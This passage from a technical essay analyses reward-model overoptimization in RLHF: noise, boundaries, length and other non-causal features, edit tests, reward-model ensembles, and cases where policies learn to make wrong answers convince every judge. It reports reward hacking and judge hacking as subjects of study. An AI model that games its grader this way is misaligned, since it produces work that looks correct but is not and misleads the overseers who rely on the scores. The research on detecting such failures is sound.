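More data could explain some of this improvement, because the best method trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. But two other methods kept the amount of data constant, either by using only the latest comparisons or by sampling from every round. They also prevented the collapse, though they reached lower gold scores. So it mattered which outputs were labelled, as we would expect if unfamiliar outputs caused the failure. The evidence is somewhat weaker for the method that used only the latest comparisons, because it was run with four random seeds instead of the usual eight.

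The levelling-off after three rounds is compatible with Gao and colleagues' formula, which predicts that at a fixed distance the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. But the experiment did not properly test the formula, because each round restarted from the base policy and so distances did not add up across rounds. When the policy continued from where it had stopped, distance accumulated, but the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This does not necessarily contradict the formula, because every round ran for the full 6,000 steps instead of covering a fraction of a fixed distance. The policy had already overoptimized in the early rounds, and a better reward model could not undo the damage.

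A cleaner test would be to train two new reward models on equal numbers of new comparisons, one on outputs from the base policy and the other on outputs from the current policy, and then score the current policy with both. If both give lower scores than the original reward model, chance errors in the original labels are a likely cause. If only the model trained on current outputs gives a lower score, the original model probably lacked data on the kind of outputs the policy now produces. This test is better at separating extreme values from noise than from causal failure, because new labels can also correct causal failure.

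### Running into a boundary

True reward can also rise and then fall when the proxy makes no random errors and its relation to true reward never changes. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. If the angle between the proxy and true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it can only move along that side, and continuing to raise the proxy may lower true reward.

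Suppose an answer can contain at most 300 words, and each word is either useful or flattering. True reward is the number of useful words. The proxy gives one point for a useful word and two for a flattering one. Starting from very short answers, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to add two flattering words for every useful one. The answer reaches the limit with 100 useful and 200 flattering words. After that, the policy can raise its score only by replacing useful words with flattering ones, until no useful words remain. True reward rises from 0 to 100 and then falls back to 0, while the proxy rises throughout.

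Karwowski and colleagues measured how often true reward rises and then falls during proxy optimization, using randomly generated rewards in small simulated environments such as grids and decision trees. This happened in 19.3% of their experiments, and was less likely when the angle between proxy and true reward was small.

They also derived a rule for when to stop training. Each time the policy meets another side, the proxy gains less per unit of distance. The rule stops training when this gain falls below a threshold that depends on the largest plausible angle between the two rewards. In the example, the proxy gains 2.24 points per unit of distance before the word limit and 0.71 after it. The angle is about 63 degrees and the threshold is 2, so the rule stops training at the limit. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average,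 depending on the environment.

It is unclear how much this mechanism contributes to overoptimization in language models. Even in the small environments, Karwowski and colleagues could not compute the shape exactly and had to approximate the path of steepest ascent. A hard boundary should slow the proxy's growth at about the point where true reward peaks, but in Gao and colleagues' runs the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d. This is some evidence against a boundary, although d is not the distance that the geometric account uses.

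The mechanism complicates the accuracy tests. In the example, if the counts of useful and flattering words vary independently and by similar amounts, the proxy picks the better of two short answers about 65% of the time. Among answers at the 300-word limit, it picks the worse one every time, because more flattering words always mean fewer useful ones. Its accuracy therefore falls as the policy moves away from the base policy, even though the reward model scores every word as before. Accuracy would also fall if the outputs were unfamiliar.

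We can tell these explanations apart by changing the word limit. If the limit caused the decline, raising it to 600 words would move the peak from 100 useful words to 200. If the reward model were failing on answers unlike its training data, raising the limit would leave the peak at 100.

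## Testing whether the reward rests on features that do not cause quality

A reward model can fail even on familiar outputs if it has learned to reward a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. To test for this, developers can change the suspected feature, keep the rest of the answer the same, and measure how both the proxy reward and the trusted score change.

### Two effects of one edit

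Let y₁ be a version of an answer with the feature and y₀ the same answer without it. The edit has two effects, averaged over many answers:

effect on the proxy = average of [proxy(y₁) − proxy(y₀)]

effect on quality = average of [trusted(y₁) − trusted(y₀)]

Causal failure shows up as a feature whose effect on the proxy reward is clearly above zero and whose effect on quality is at or below zero. If both effects are positive but the effect on the proxy is larger, the feature is part of quality and the proxy gives it too much weight. Comparing the sizes of the two effects requires putting both scores on a common scale.

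Here is an invented example for answer length.

| Content | Length | Proxy reward | Trusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | Short | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Thin | Long | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Full | Short | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Full | Long | 6.2 | 6.0 |

Lengthening an answer without changing its content raises the proxy score by 1.2 points and leaves the trusted score unchanged. Improving the content at a fixed length raises the proxy score by 2 points and the trusted score by 3.

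Simply comparing long answers with short ones would hide the problem. Suppose 80% of the long answers have full content and 80% of the short ones have thin content. Long answers then average 5.8 on the proxy and 5.4 on the trusted score, while short answers average 3.4 on the proxy and 3.6 on the trusted score. Length would appear to add 1.8 points of quality even though it adds none.

Lengthening answers also helps separate causal failure from noise and extreme values. If long answers only get noisier scores, lengthening them makes the scores more variable without changing the average. If the reward model has extrapolated too far, lengthening a short answer raises both the proxy score and the true score, while lengthening an already long answer raises only the proxy score. Developers should therefore start from answers of several lengths. This edit cannot identify adversarial behaviour,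 because it tests the reward model and not the policy's reasons for exploiting it.

### Why a rewrite changes more than the feature

For a verifier, a script can often make the edit exactly, for example by adding "Certainly" to wrong answers to see whether they now pass. Editing prose is harder because the usual method, asking a language model for a rewrite, tends to change other things too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used film reviews to show that a rewrite meant to change one feature can also change others. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel. The first letter should make no difference to the reward. One review with typos scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. Comparing the two scores would suggest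 that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel again, and this third version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is correct. Suppose a rewrite's score is the sum of two parts:

score = f(feature) + g(side effects)

GPT-4o produced both rewrites, so g is the same for both on average and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This requires that the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the reward without interacting with the feature. As the researchers added more typos, the double-rewrite estimate across the whole set of reviews stayed near zero, while the other estimates became less accurate.

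Reber and colleagues then tested several leading reward models. Simple comparisons of long and short answers gave much larger length effects than double rewrites, and they concluded that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. One of their samples, an answer about video games written mostly without capital letters, scored 0.117. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, and shortening that rewrite lowered the score only to 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 with one rewrite and 0.007 with two. Over the eight length samples they print for this dataset, the average effect is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight samples are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how much of an apparent length effect can come from tidier writing.

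Length is also a harder case than the first letter of a review. To lengthen an answer, a model has to add content, perhaps a useful fact, and to shorten one it has to remove content. These side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they may not cancel. Some evidence suggests that direction matters for other features too. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini gave direct rewrites an average quality score of 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature but only 7.97 when they removed one. Developers can partly guard against this problem by applying the trusted score to the same rewrites. If lengthening has added useful facts, the trusted score should rise too, and developers will not mistake the result for pure length bias.

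Developers can also filter out bad edits. *DynaCF* (2026) rejects rewrites that share too few words with the original, and applies stricter limits to mathematics and code, where a small change can make a correct answer wrong. This filter is useful, but it can miss edits such as deleting "not" from a sentence, which reverses the meaning and keeps almost every word. Someone still has to read a sample of the edits. Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

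### Training on edited answers

If non-causal features contribute to a failure, a reward model that has learned to ignore them should fail less. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model, called Crome, on two kinds of extra data. In the first, a language model improved or worsened one real aspect of an answer, such as its accuracy, and the reward model learned to prefer the better version. In the second, the researchers paired two answers with an unrelated question and labelled them a tie. Neither answer helps with that question, so differences in length or style should not affect the reward. This approach needs no list of suspect features, and it avoids style rewrites, which can accidentally change the content.

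Crome raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs, from 81.2% to 87.8%. On a second benchmark, which changes the wording of inputs but not their meaning, it gained up to 9.1 percentage points and did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Every version trained with ties also beat the version trained only on improved and worsened answers. This is the best evidence here that non-causal features were part of the problem, because the overall gains could partly come from the improved and worsened answers, which also teach the model more about quality itself.

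The best-of-n results are less clear. When Crome and an ordinary reward model each chose the best of 4 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 28.1% of the time and the other model's 13.9% of the time, with the rest tied. With 32 answers, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. Srivastava and colleagues take this as evidence that Crome is robust to rare misleading features, which appear more often as n grows. But there were fewer ties with 32 answers, and Crome won about two-thirds of the decided cases both times, so its advantage did not grow with stronger selection.

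The unrelated question is also a quick diagnostic. If a reward model consistently scores long answers higher than short ones when neither addresses the question, it probably rewards length itself. This evidence is only suggestive, because a reward model may score irrelevant answers differently from relevant ones.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate features that cause quality from those that do not, without editing answers. Their reward model splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. Training removes from the other part information that predicts human preferences. They report that the reward is less sensitive to length and flattery. However, if longer answers usually win in the training data, length predicts preferences, so this objective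 alone gives the model little reason to put length in the unused part. Showing that length does not cause quality requires either an edit or data in which the correlation differs.

### Planting a feature on purpose

Nobody knows for certain which features a real reward model relies on. Researchers can get around this by planting a feature in the training data and checking whether the model learns to reward it.

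*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds a phrase to the start of the preferred answers in the training data, "Sure" for helpfulness and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" for harmlessness. In the test data, it adds the phrase to the worse answers instead. A reward model that relies on the phrase will then score the worse answer higher, while one that relies on content should still score the better one higher.

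"Sure" is a cleaner test than the refusal phrase. Refusing a harmful request is often the right response, so a model that rewards the refusal phrase may have learned something true about harmlessness.

Balashankar and colleagues used the experiment to test *calibration*, which replaces an answer's score with the share of the base policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower. Calibrated models were more accurate on the reversed data, which the researchers interpret as less reliance on the phrase. This is puzzling because they also prove that calibration can turn a difference between two answers to the same prompt into a tie but never reverses their order. If ties count as half right, calibration would raise the accuracy of a model that is usually wrong, even if the model relies on the phrase as much as before. Researchers who run planted-feature experiments should therefore report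 ties separately and include accuracy on test data without the phrase.

Developers can also check an edit test by training a copy of their reward model on data with a planted phrase, then seeing whether adding and removing the phrase reveals its effect on the reward. If the test misses the planted flaw, its failure to find a flaw in the original model is only weak evidence that none exists.

### How much of the failure is length?

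Researchers have studied length more than any other feature. *A Long Way to Go* used 7-billion-parameter models, small by current standards, in three settings: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and dialogue (RLCD). To see how much of the gain in proxy reward came from longer answers, it grouped answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and measured the gain within each band. It also trained policies on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The win rates below are against the model before reinforcement learning, with language models as judges in place of human annotators.

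| Measurement | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reward gain left within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length alone worked about as well as training on the reward model. That is a poor result for the reward models, but it does not prove that the judges preferred answers just because they were longer. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers sampled without this training averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Training for length must also have changed the answers in some other way that the judges preferred.

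The researchers also balanced the training data so that the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so length may have been most of what it had learned. On Stack, balancing produced a policy that beat the ordinary one in 57% of comparisons and whose answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so an imbalance in the data does not fully explain why reward models favour long answers.

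These results are compatible with the much smaller effects that Reber and colleagues found. The reward models differed, and a correlation between length and reward also includes the effects of whatever tends to come with length, such as extra detail and tidier formatting. Reber and colleagues used double rewrites to try to remove those effects.

If length caused overoptimization, correcting for length should prevent it. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by adding a length correction to DPO in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the correction may have made the decline worse. They also measured how well an answer's length predicted the reward implied by the policy. Length predicted it best in smaller models and in policies that stayed close to the base policy. If length were driving the decline, we would expect it to predict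 the reward better as policies moved further away, so this is some evidence that the decline had another cause.

Correcting for length can also lead to a different flaw. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty of 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the policy became overconfident, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the base policy's level, so the penalty caused the changes.

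A small model shows how this could happen. Suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed among the base policy's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of −0.5 because longer answers hedge more. The reward model gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 per unit of confidence. With a KL penalty coefficient of 1, ideal training shifts each feature by its own weight plus −0.5 times the other's weight:

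length: 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

confidence: 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0

When the reward for length is removed, length shifts by −0.25 and confidence by 0.5. The reward model already overvalued confidence, but its preference for length was cancelling the effect.

A reward model that favours long answers has a real flaw, but perhaps not the one that lowers true reward. A developer can test whether length is the cause by removing it from the reward, optimizing again and seeing whether the trusted score still falls. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can replace this step, even if the true reward of those answers is known, because a new flaw may appear only in the outputs that result from optimizing the corrected reward. The paper recommends testing at least two policies under best-of-n or further training, and tracking confidence and flattery as well as length. It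 surveys 30 published corrections and finds that none was reported with enough evidence to show that it worked.

### Finding long answers or making answers longer

According to Garrabrant, sampling avoids causal failure but intervening does not. For example, choosing tall people helps find good basketball players, but wearing high heels does not make someone play better. This difference gives a test that does not require knowing which feature is responsible.

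For language models, best-of-n is closest to sampling, because it leaves the policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning is closer to intervening, because it can teach the policy to produce the rewarded feature. A test should compare the two at equal proxy reward, because they use KL divergence so differently. If the policy trained with reinforcement learning has learned to add a feature that does not cause quality, it should have a lower true reward than best-of-n at the same proxy reward.

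Suppose a reward model measures only length, and an answer's length is the sum of two independent parts, content and padding, each normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that are 2 units longer than average then have, on average, 1 more unit of content and 1 more unit of padding. Best-of-n sampling therefore gains half a unit of content per unit of length, while a policy that learns to pad its answers gains none. Best-of-n still selects for padding, but the padding acts like random noise, so a failure that comes from rewarding a non-causal feature can look like one that comes from noise.

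Gao and colleagues made this comparison between proxy and gold scores. At first, the gap was larger for reinforcement learning, which needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Later, reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. Causal failure predicts the early gap, which also fits Rafailov and colleagues' finding that policies close to the base policy rely more on length, though that study used a different training method. The higher peak does not fit a policy that only learns to pad its answers, but training can also teach a policy to write better ones.

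The test has a deeper problem, because reinforcement learning is not always an intervention in Garrabrant's sense. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(proxy(y)/β)

where π₀ is the base policy. Two answers to the same prompt with equal proxy rewards are multiplied by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the base policy. Ideal training therefore does not favour padded answers over informative ones with the same score, and neither does best-of-n. Any difference in true reward at a given score comes from the ways in which real training departs from this ideal, for instance by learning a habit on some prompts and applying it to all of them. Gao and colleagues' main runs had no KL penalty at all, so they had more room to depart from it.

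A larger gap under reinforcement learning can also have other causes. At equal proxy reward, reinforcement learning usually moves outputs further from the base policy, so the reward model may be failing because those outputs are unlike its training data. A policy that deliberately exploits its grader could produce the same gap. *A Long Way to Go* reports the opposite pattern in its length experiments on WebGPT and RLCD, where training for length brought improvement but selecting for it brought little or none.

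The comparison is more informative when combined with an edit. Suppose that answers from best-of-n and reinforcement learning both have an average proxy reward of 2.0, but trusted scores of 1.2 and 0.7 respectively. Developers then shorten both sets without removing content. If the proxy rewards fall to 1.9 and 1.4 while the trusted scores stay the same, padding had raised the proxy reward by 0.5 more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, which accounts for the whole gap in trusted scores. If both proxy rewards stay near 2.0, padding does not explain the gap, and developers should look for another feature or test whether the outputs are too unfamiliar for the reward model.

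## What disagreement among reward models shows

Editing answers works best when developers already suspect a particular feature. When they don't, they can have several reward models or judges, called an *ensemble*, score the same outputs and see where the scores differ. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), this is the most common way to measure the uncertainty of reward models in RLHF. It can reveal errors that only one model makes, but it misses errors that all the models make.

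### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

Suppose five reward models score an answer whose true quality is 5. If one model has a quirk that adds 5 points, the scores are 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5. If every model overrates the answer by one point, the scores are 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6. The average is 6 in both cases, but only the first set of scores shows that something is wrong.

Afrin and Shihab give formulas for the general case. Let J judges make errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Then

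variance of the average error = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores for one answer, after correcting for some judges being more lenient than others on that prompt. The two quantities always add up to σ², so whatever part of the error does not show up as disagreement remains in the average. The first formula also gives the number of independent judges that would be equally reliable:

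effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Five judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. If each judge's error variance σ² is 1, their average error has a variance of 0.68 and their expected disagreement is 0.32. With independent errors, the variance would be 0.2 and the expected disagreement 0.8. Among judges that are equally accurate individually, more disagreement therefore means a more reliable average. Adding judges helps little when errors are correlated, because at ρ = 0.6 even an unlimited number are equivalent to only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent judges.

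To calculate ρ, developers need a trusted score, since the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error they share.

### What best-of-K can exploit

Selection turns the remaining error into a loss of quality. If a policy generates K answers and the ensemble picks the one with the highest average score, Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's score exceeds its quality, on average, by at most

√(2v log K)

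where v is the variance of the average error. The formula assumes that large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution, and it leaves out any leniency the judges share on that prompt.

With K = 16 and σ² = 1, the bound is 2.35 points for one judge, 1.94 for five judges with ρ = 0.6, and 1.05 for five independent judges. Raising K to 256 multiplies each figure by 1.41, because the bound grows as the square root of log K. The loss of quality compared with the best of the K answers is at most twice the bound. In simulations with normal errors, the actual overstatement never exceeded about 56% of the bound.

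The bound is less useful for reinforcement learning. It still applies when earlier scores influence later answers, but only if errors on those answers stay within the same limits. Training can break that condition by moving the policy to outputs that the judges score less accurately.

### How many judges a panel is worth

A panel of language models provides far fewer independent votes than it has models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was taken to be the majority view of 100 human annotators. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to pick the better of two answers from RewardBench.

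| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Even when Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

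The frontier models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlapped more. Using models from different companies did not help much, since the average error correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak judges doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 for the six frontier models to 3.8. This number measures how independent the judges' errors are, not how many they make, and the three frontier models from different companies still had a more accurate majority vote than the mixed panel, at 93.3% against 91.5%. For diagnosis, a weaker judge that makes different mistakes may be more useful than another strong judge.

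Hossain and colleagues show that if only a few judges share a weakness, the correlation averaged over all pairs of judges can fall while majority decisions get worse. Developers should therefore check which judges fail together as well as how often they do.

### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in RLHF. They used Gao and colleagues' synthetic design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion and proxies of mostly 44 million. Each ensemble contained five reward models trained on the same comparisons, with different random seeds for the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

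They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty proportional to the variance from the mean. In the example with scores of 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5, these rules give 6, 5 and, with a penalty of half the variance, 4. When every model gives a 6, all three rules give 6, so none of them corrects an error that all five models share.

With best-of-n, the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500. Averaging the scores led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final gold score compared with a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the first two rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the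 gold score.

These results are evidence about two of the causes, noise and extreme values. Noisy labels made the reward models disagree much more from the start, as expected if each model had learned somewhat different errors from those labels. With clean labels, the variance of the scores nearly tripled during training when the policy optimized the mean, which suggests that the policy was reaching outputs on which the models extrapolated differently. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty.

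That last figure does not show that the penalized reward was sound. Once the reward includes a penalty for disagreement, training directly reduces disagreement, and a policy can do this by finding errors that the models share. Developers who use such a penalty should therefore keep some reward models out of the ensemble and use them to check the policy.

The study provides little evidence about causal failure, because a non-causal feature that the gold model rewards counts as true reward. All five models also learned from the same flipped labels, so any error those labels caused in every model would not appear as disagreement.

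### Different pretraining and the same hacks

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times, which produced 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant, which both used human preferences, and writing summaries consistent with a source text.

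The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but differed much more when used to select answers. On the first two tasks, two reward models with different pretraining scored different answers highest out of 16 more than half the time. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's outputs diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

Ensembles of reward models worked best when their members had different pretraining. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with the largest reward models beat the base policy 90% of the time with these ensembles, 87.3% when the members differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single reward model, as judged by an even larger reward model. Models with the same pretraining also overrated one another's chosen answers, so some of their errors must have come from the pretrained model they shared. These errors grew as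 training changed the policy, which is consistent with extreme-value failure.

However, some hacks earned high reward from whole ensembles. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up about half the outputs of policies trained on three of the five reward models, and of the policy trained on the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

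Eisenstein and colleagues offer two explanations. The reward models may have learned to associate these features with quality, which would be causal failure. They may also have extrapolated in the same wrong way to outputs far from their training data, which would be extreme-value failure. The summaries fit the first explanation fairly well, since people had slightly preferred longer summaries. The lists fit it less well, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. But a reward model could still have learned to credit lists if, for example, answers with lists in its data tended to have worse content but were preferred as often as other answers.

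The amount of hacking detected also depended on which model provided the trusted score. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. PaLM 2, a general-purpose model that had not been trained on these data, detected more hacking during reinforcement learning than the larger reward model did.

### Wrong answers that convince every judge

The strongest evidence of a mistake shared across model families comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without a reference solution. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou had the model answer without first reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that it could wrongly accept.

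After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The policy had learned to make its wrong answers more convincing. They were cleanly laid out and not longer, but their arithmetic was faulty. In a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy did not grow.

Zhou then gave the answers to judges that were not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

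| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

A rule that required all three families to accept an answer still passed 55% of the wrong ones, and 65% on average over the three runs. Correlation between the judges explains only part of this. Each judge accepted so many wrong answers that all three would have accepted about 47% of them even if their verdicts on those answers had been independent. A correlation calculated only from wrong answers would therefore understate the problem, because it does not capture an error that makes every judge more likely to accept all wrong answers.

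Training on the strict ensemble raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, accepted 56% of wrong answers before training and 85% after. Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. The ensemble is then also more likely to accept plausible answers, right or wrong, under any voting rule where an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer.

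*Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way even when the reward is averaged over several judges.* In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average of four models' confidence that an answer was correct. Averaging made the reward curve smoother, as one would expect if it removed noise peculiar to each model. But accuracy collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. Showing the judges the true answer in 1% of cases largely prevented the collapse.

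A better judge helps somewhat. In the table, Qwen3-14B accepted fewer of the hacked answers than Qwen3-4B. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that, across 12 combinations of judge and policy, policies hacked less deeply when the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Making the judge answer first

Changing how the judge reached its verdict helped most in Zhou's experiments. On a subset of 128 questions, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure. On the same subset, it accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two and accept only a match. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem gave a similar rate on the full test set.

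A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The actual false-positive rate was 71.9%, about ten times as high. If the judge tried to solve the problem as instructed, seeing the policy's answer must have influenced it.

This comparison changes two things at once. The judge has to commit to an answer, and a strict matching rule then replaces its overall verdict. The method also requires a judge that can solve the task. Here the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the same model got them right only about 20% of the time when it answered without extended reasoning. Few developers will have a judge with such an advantage over the policy.

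Zhou's coding experiment shows how much this matters and that the failure doesn't require training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20. When the judge selected from all 16, the gap grew to 0.59, while the share of selected programs that passed the hidden unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Making the judge write its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B judge. For the 1.7B judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong, it increased the gap from 0.59 to 0.64.

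The most likely explanation for the coding result is causal failure, in which judges reward a plausible appearance that often accompanies correct work but does not make it correct. Unfamiliar outputs are an unlikely explanation, because best-of-16 moves at most 1.8 nats from the base policy and selects only programs that the policy already writes. Errors peculiar to one judge are not enough to explain the result either, because three judges from two families all accepted the same 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times as many as independent judges would have.

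The size of the failure depends on how often the policy is wrong. Zhou writes the gap between pass rate and accuracy as

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The gap therefore cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. When Zhou let the policy reason before answering, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap reached only 0.09. The effect also varies between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose clearly in three of five runs and not at all in the other two.

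### Right answers that every judge rejects

Several judges can also wrongly doubt the same answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for saying "I don't know". They made each judge strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

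Judge models from four developers rejected many of the same correct answers, especially about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. After training on the majority vote of five judges, a Qwen model declined to name 85% of the former capitals it could name before training, and a Llama model declined to name 95%. Models trained on individual judges retained the answers and gave most of them correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

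Yue and Vance found the problem by breaking down refusals by type of question. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal it, because equally strict random rejections produced similar totals. Developers who look for shared errors only among high-scoring outputs would also miss it, since it made the policy stop giving good answers.

### Reading high and low disagreement

If disagreement among reward models rises as training increases the proxy reward, the policy is probably reaching outputs on which the models make different errors. Developers can check whether the policy is exploiting one model in particular by comparing the scores of the reward model used in training with those of models the policy was not trained against. If only the model used in training rates the new outputs highly, the error is specific to that model. Changing one part of the reward models' training at a time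 can also help locate the source of an error. If the error disappears in models with different pretraining but remains in those with a different fine-tuning seed, it probably comes from the pretrained model.

Reward models that often disagree can also share mistakes. In Zhou's main experiment, all three judges accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and at least one judge rejected each of the other 45%.

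Reward models may disagree little because the reward is sound or because they share a mistake, and only comparison with a trusted score can show which is true. Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical training that this score must not rely on the same list of criteria as the judges.

Disagreement among reward models cannot show whether a shared mistake is causal or comes from extreme values, even when a trusted score confirms the mistake. Five reward models may overrate lists because they all learned to reward them, or because they all extrapolate badly to answers made up almost entirely of lists. An edit test can help distinguish these explanations. If turning ordinary answers from the base policy into lists raises all five scores but not the trusted score, the failure is probably causal.

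## Testing whether the model is working against its grader

Noise, extreme values and non-causal features are flaws in the proxy, so developers can look for them in the grader's scores. Adversarial failure, as Garrabrant describes it, also requires an agent with aims of its own. In an ordinary training run, only the policy could be that agent, and nobody gave it such aims on purpose.

### What would make a failure adversarial

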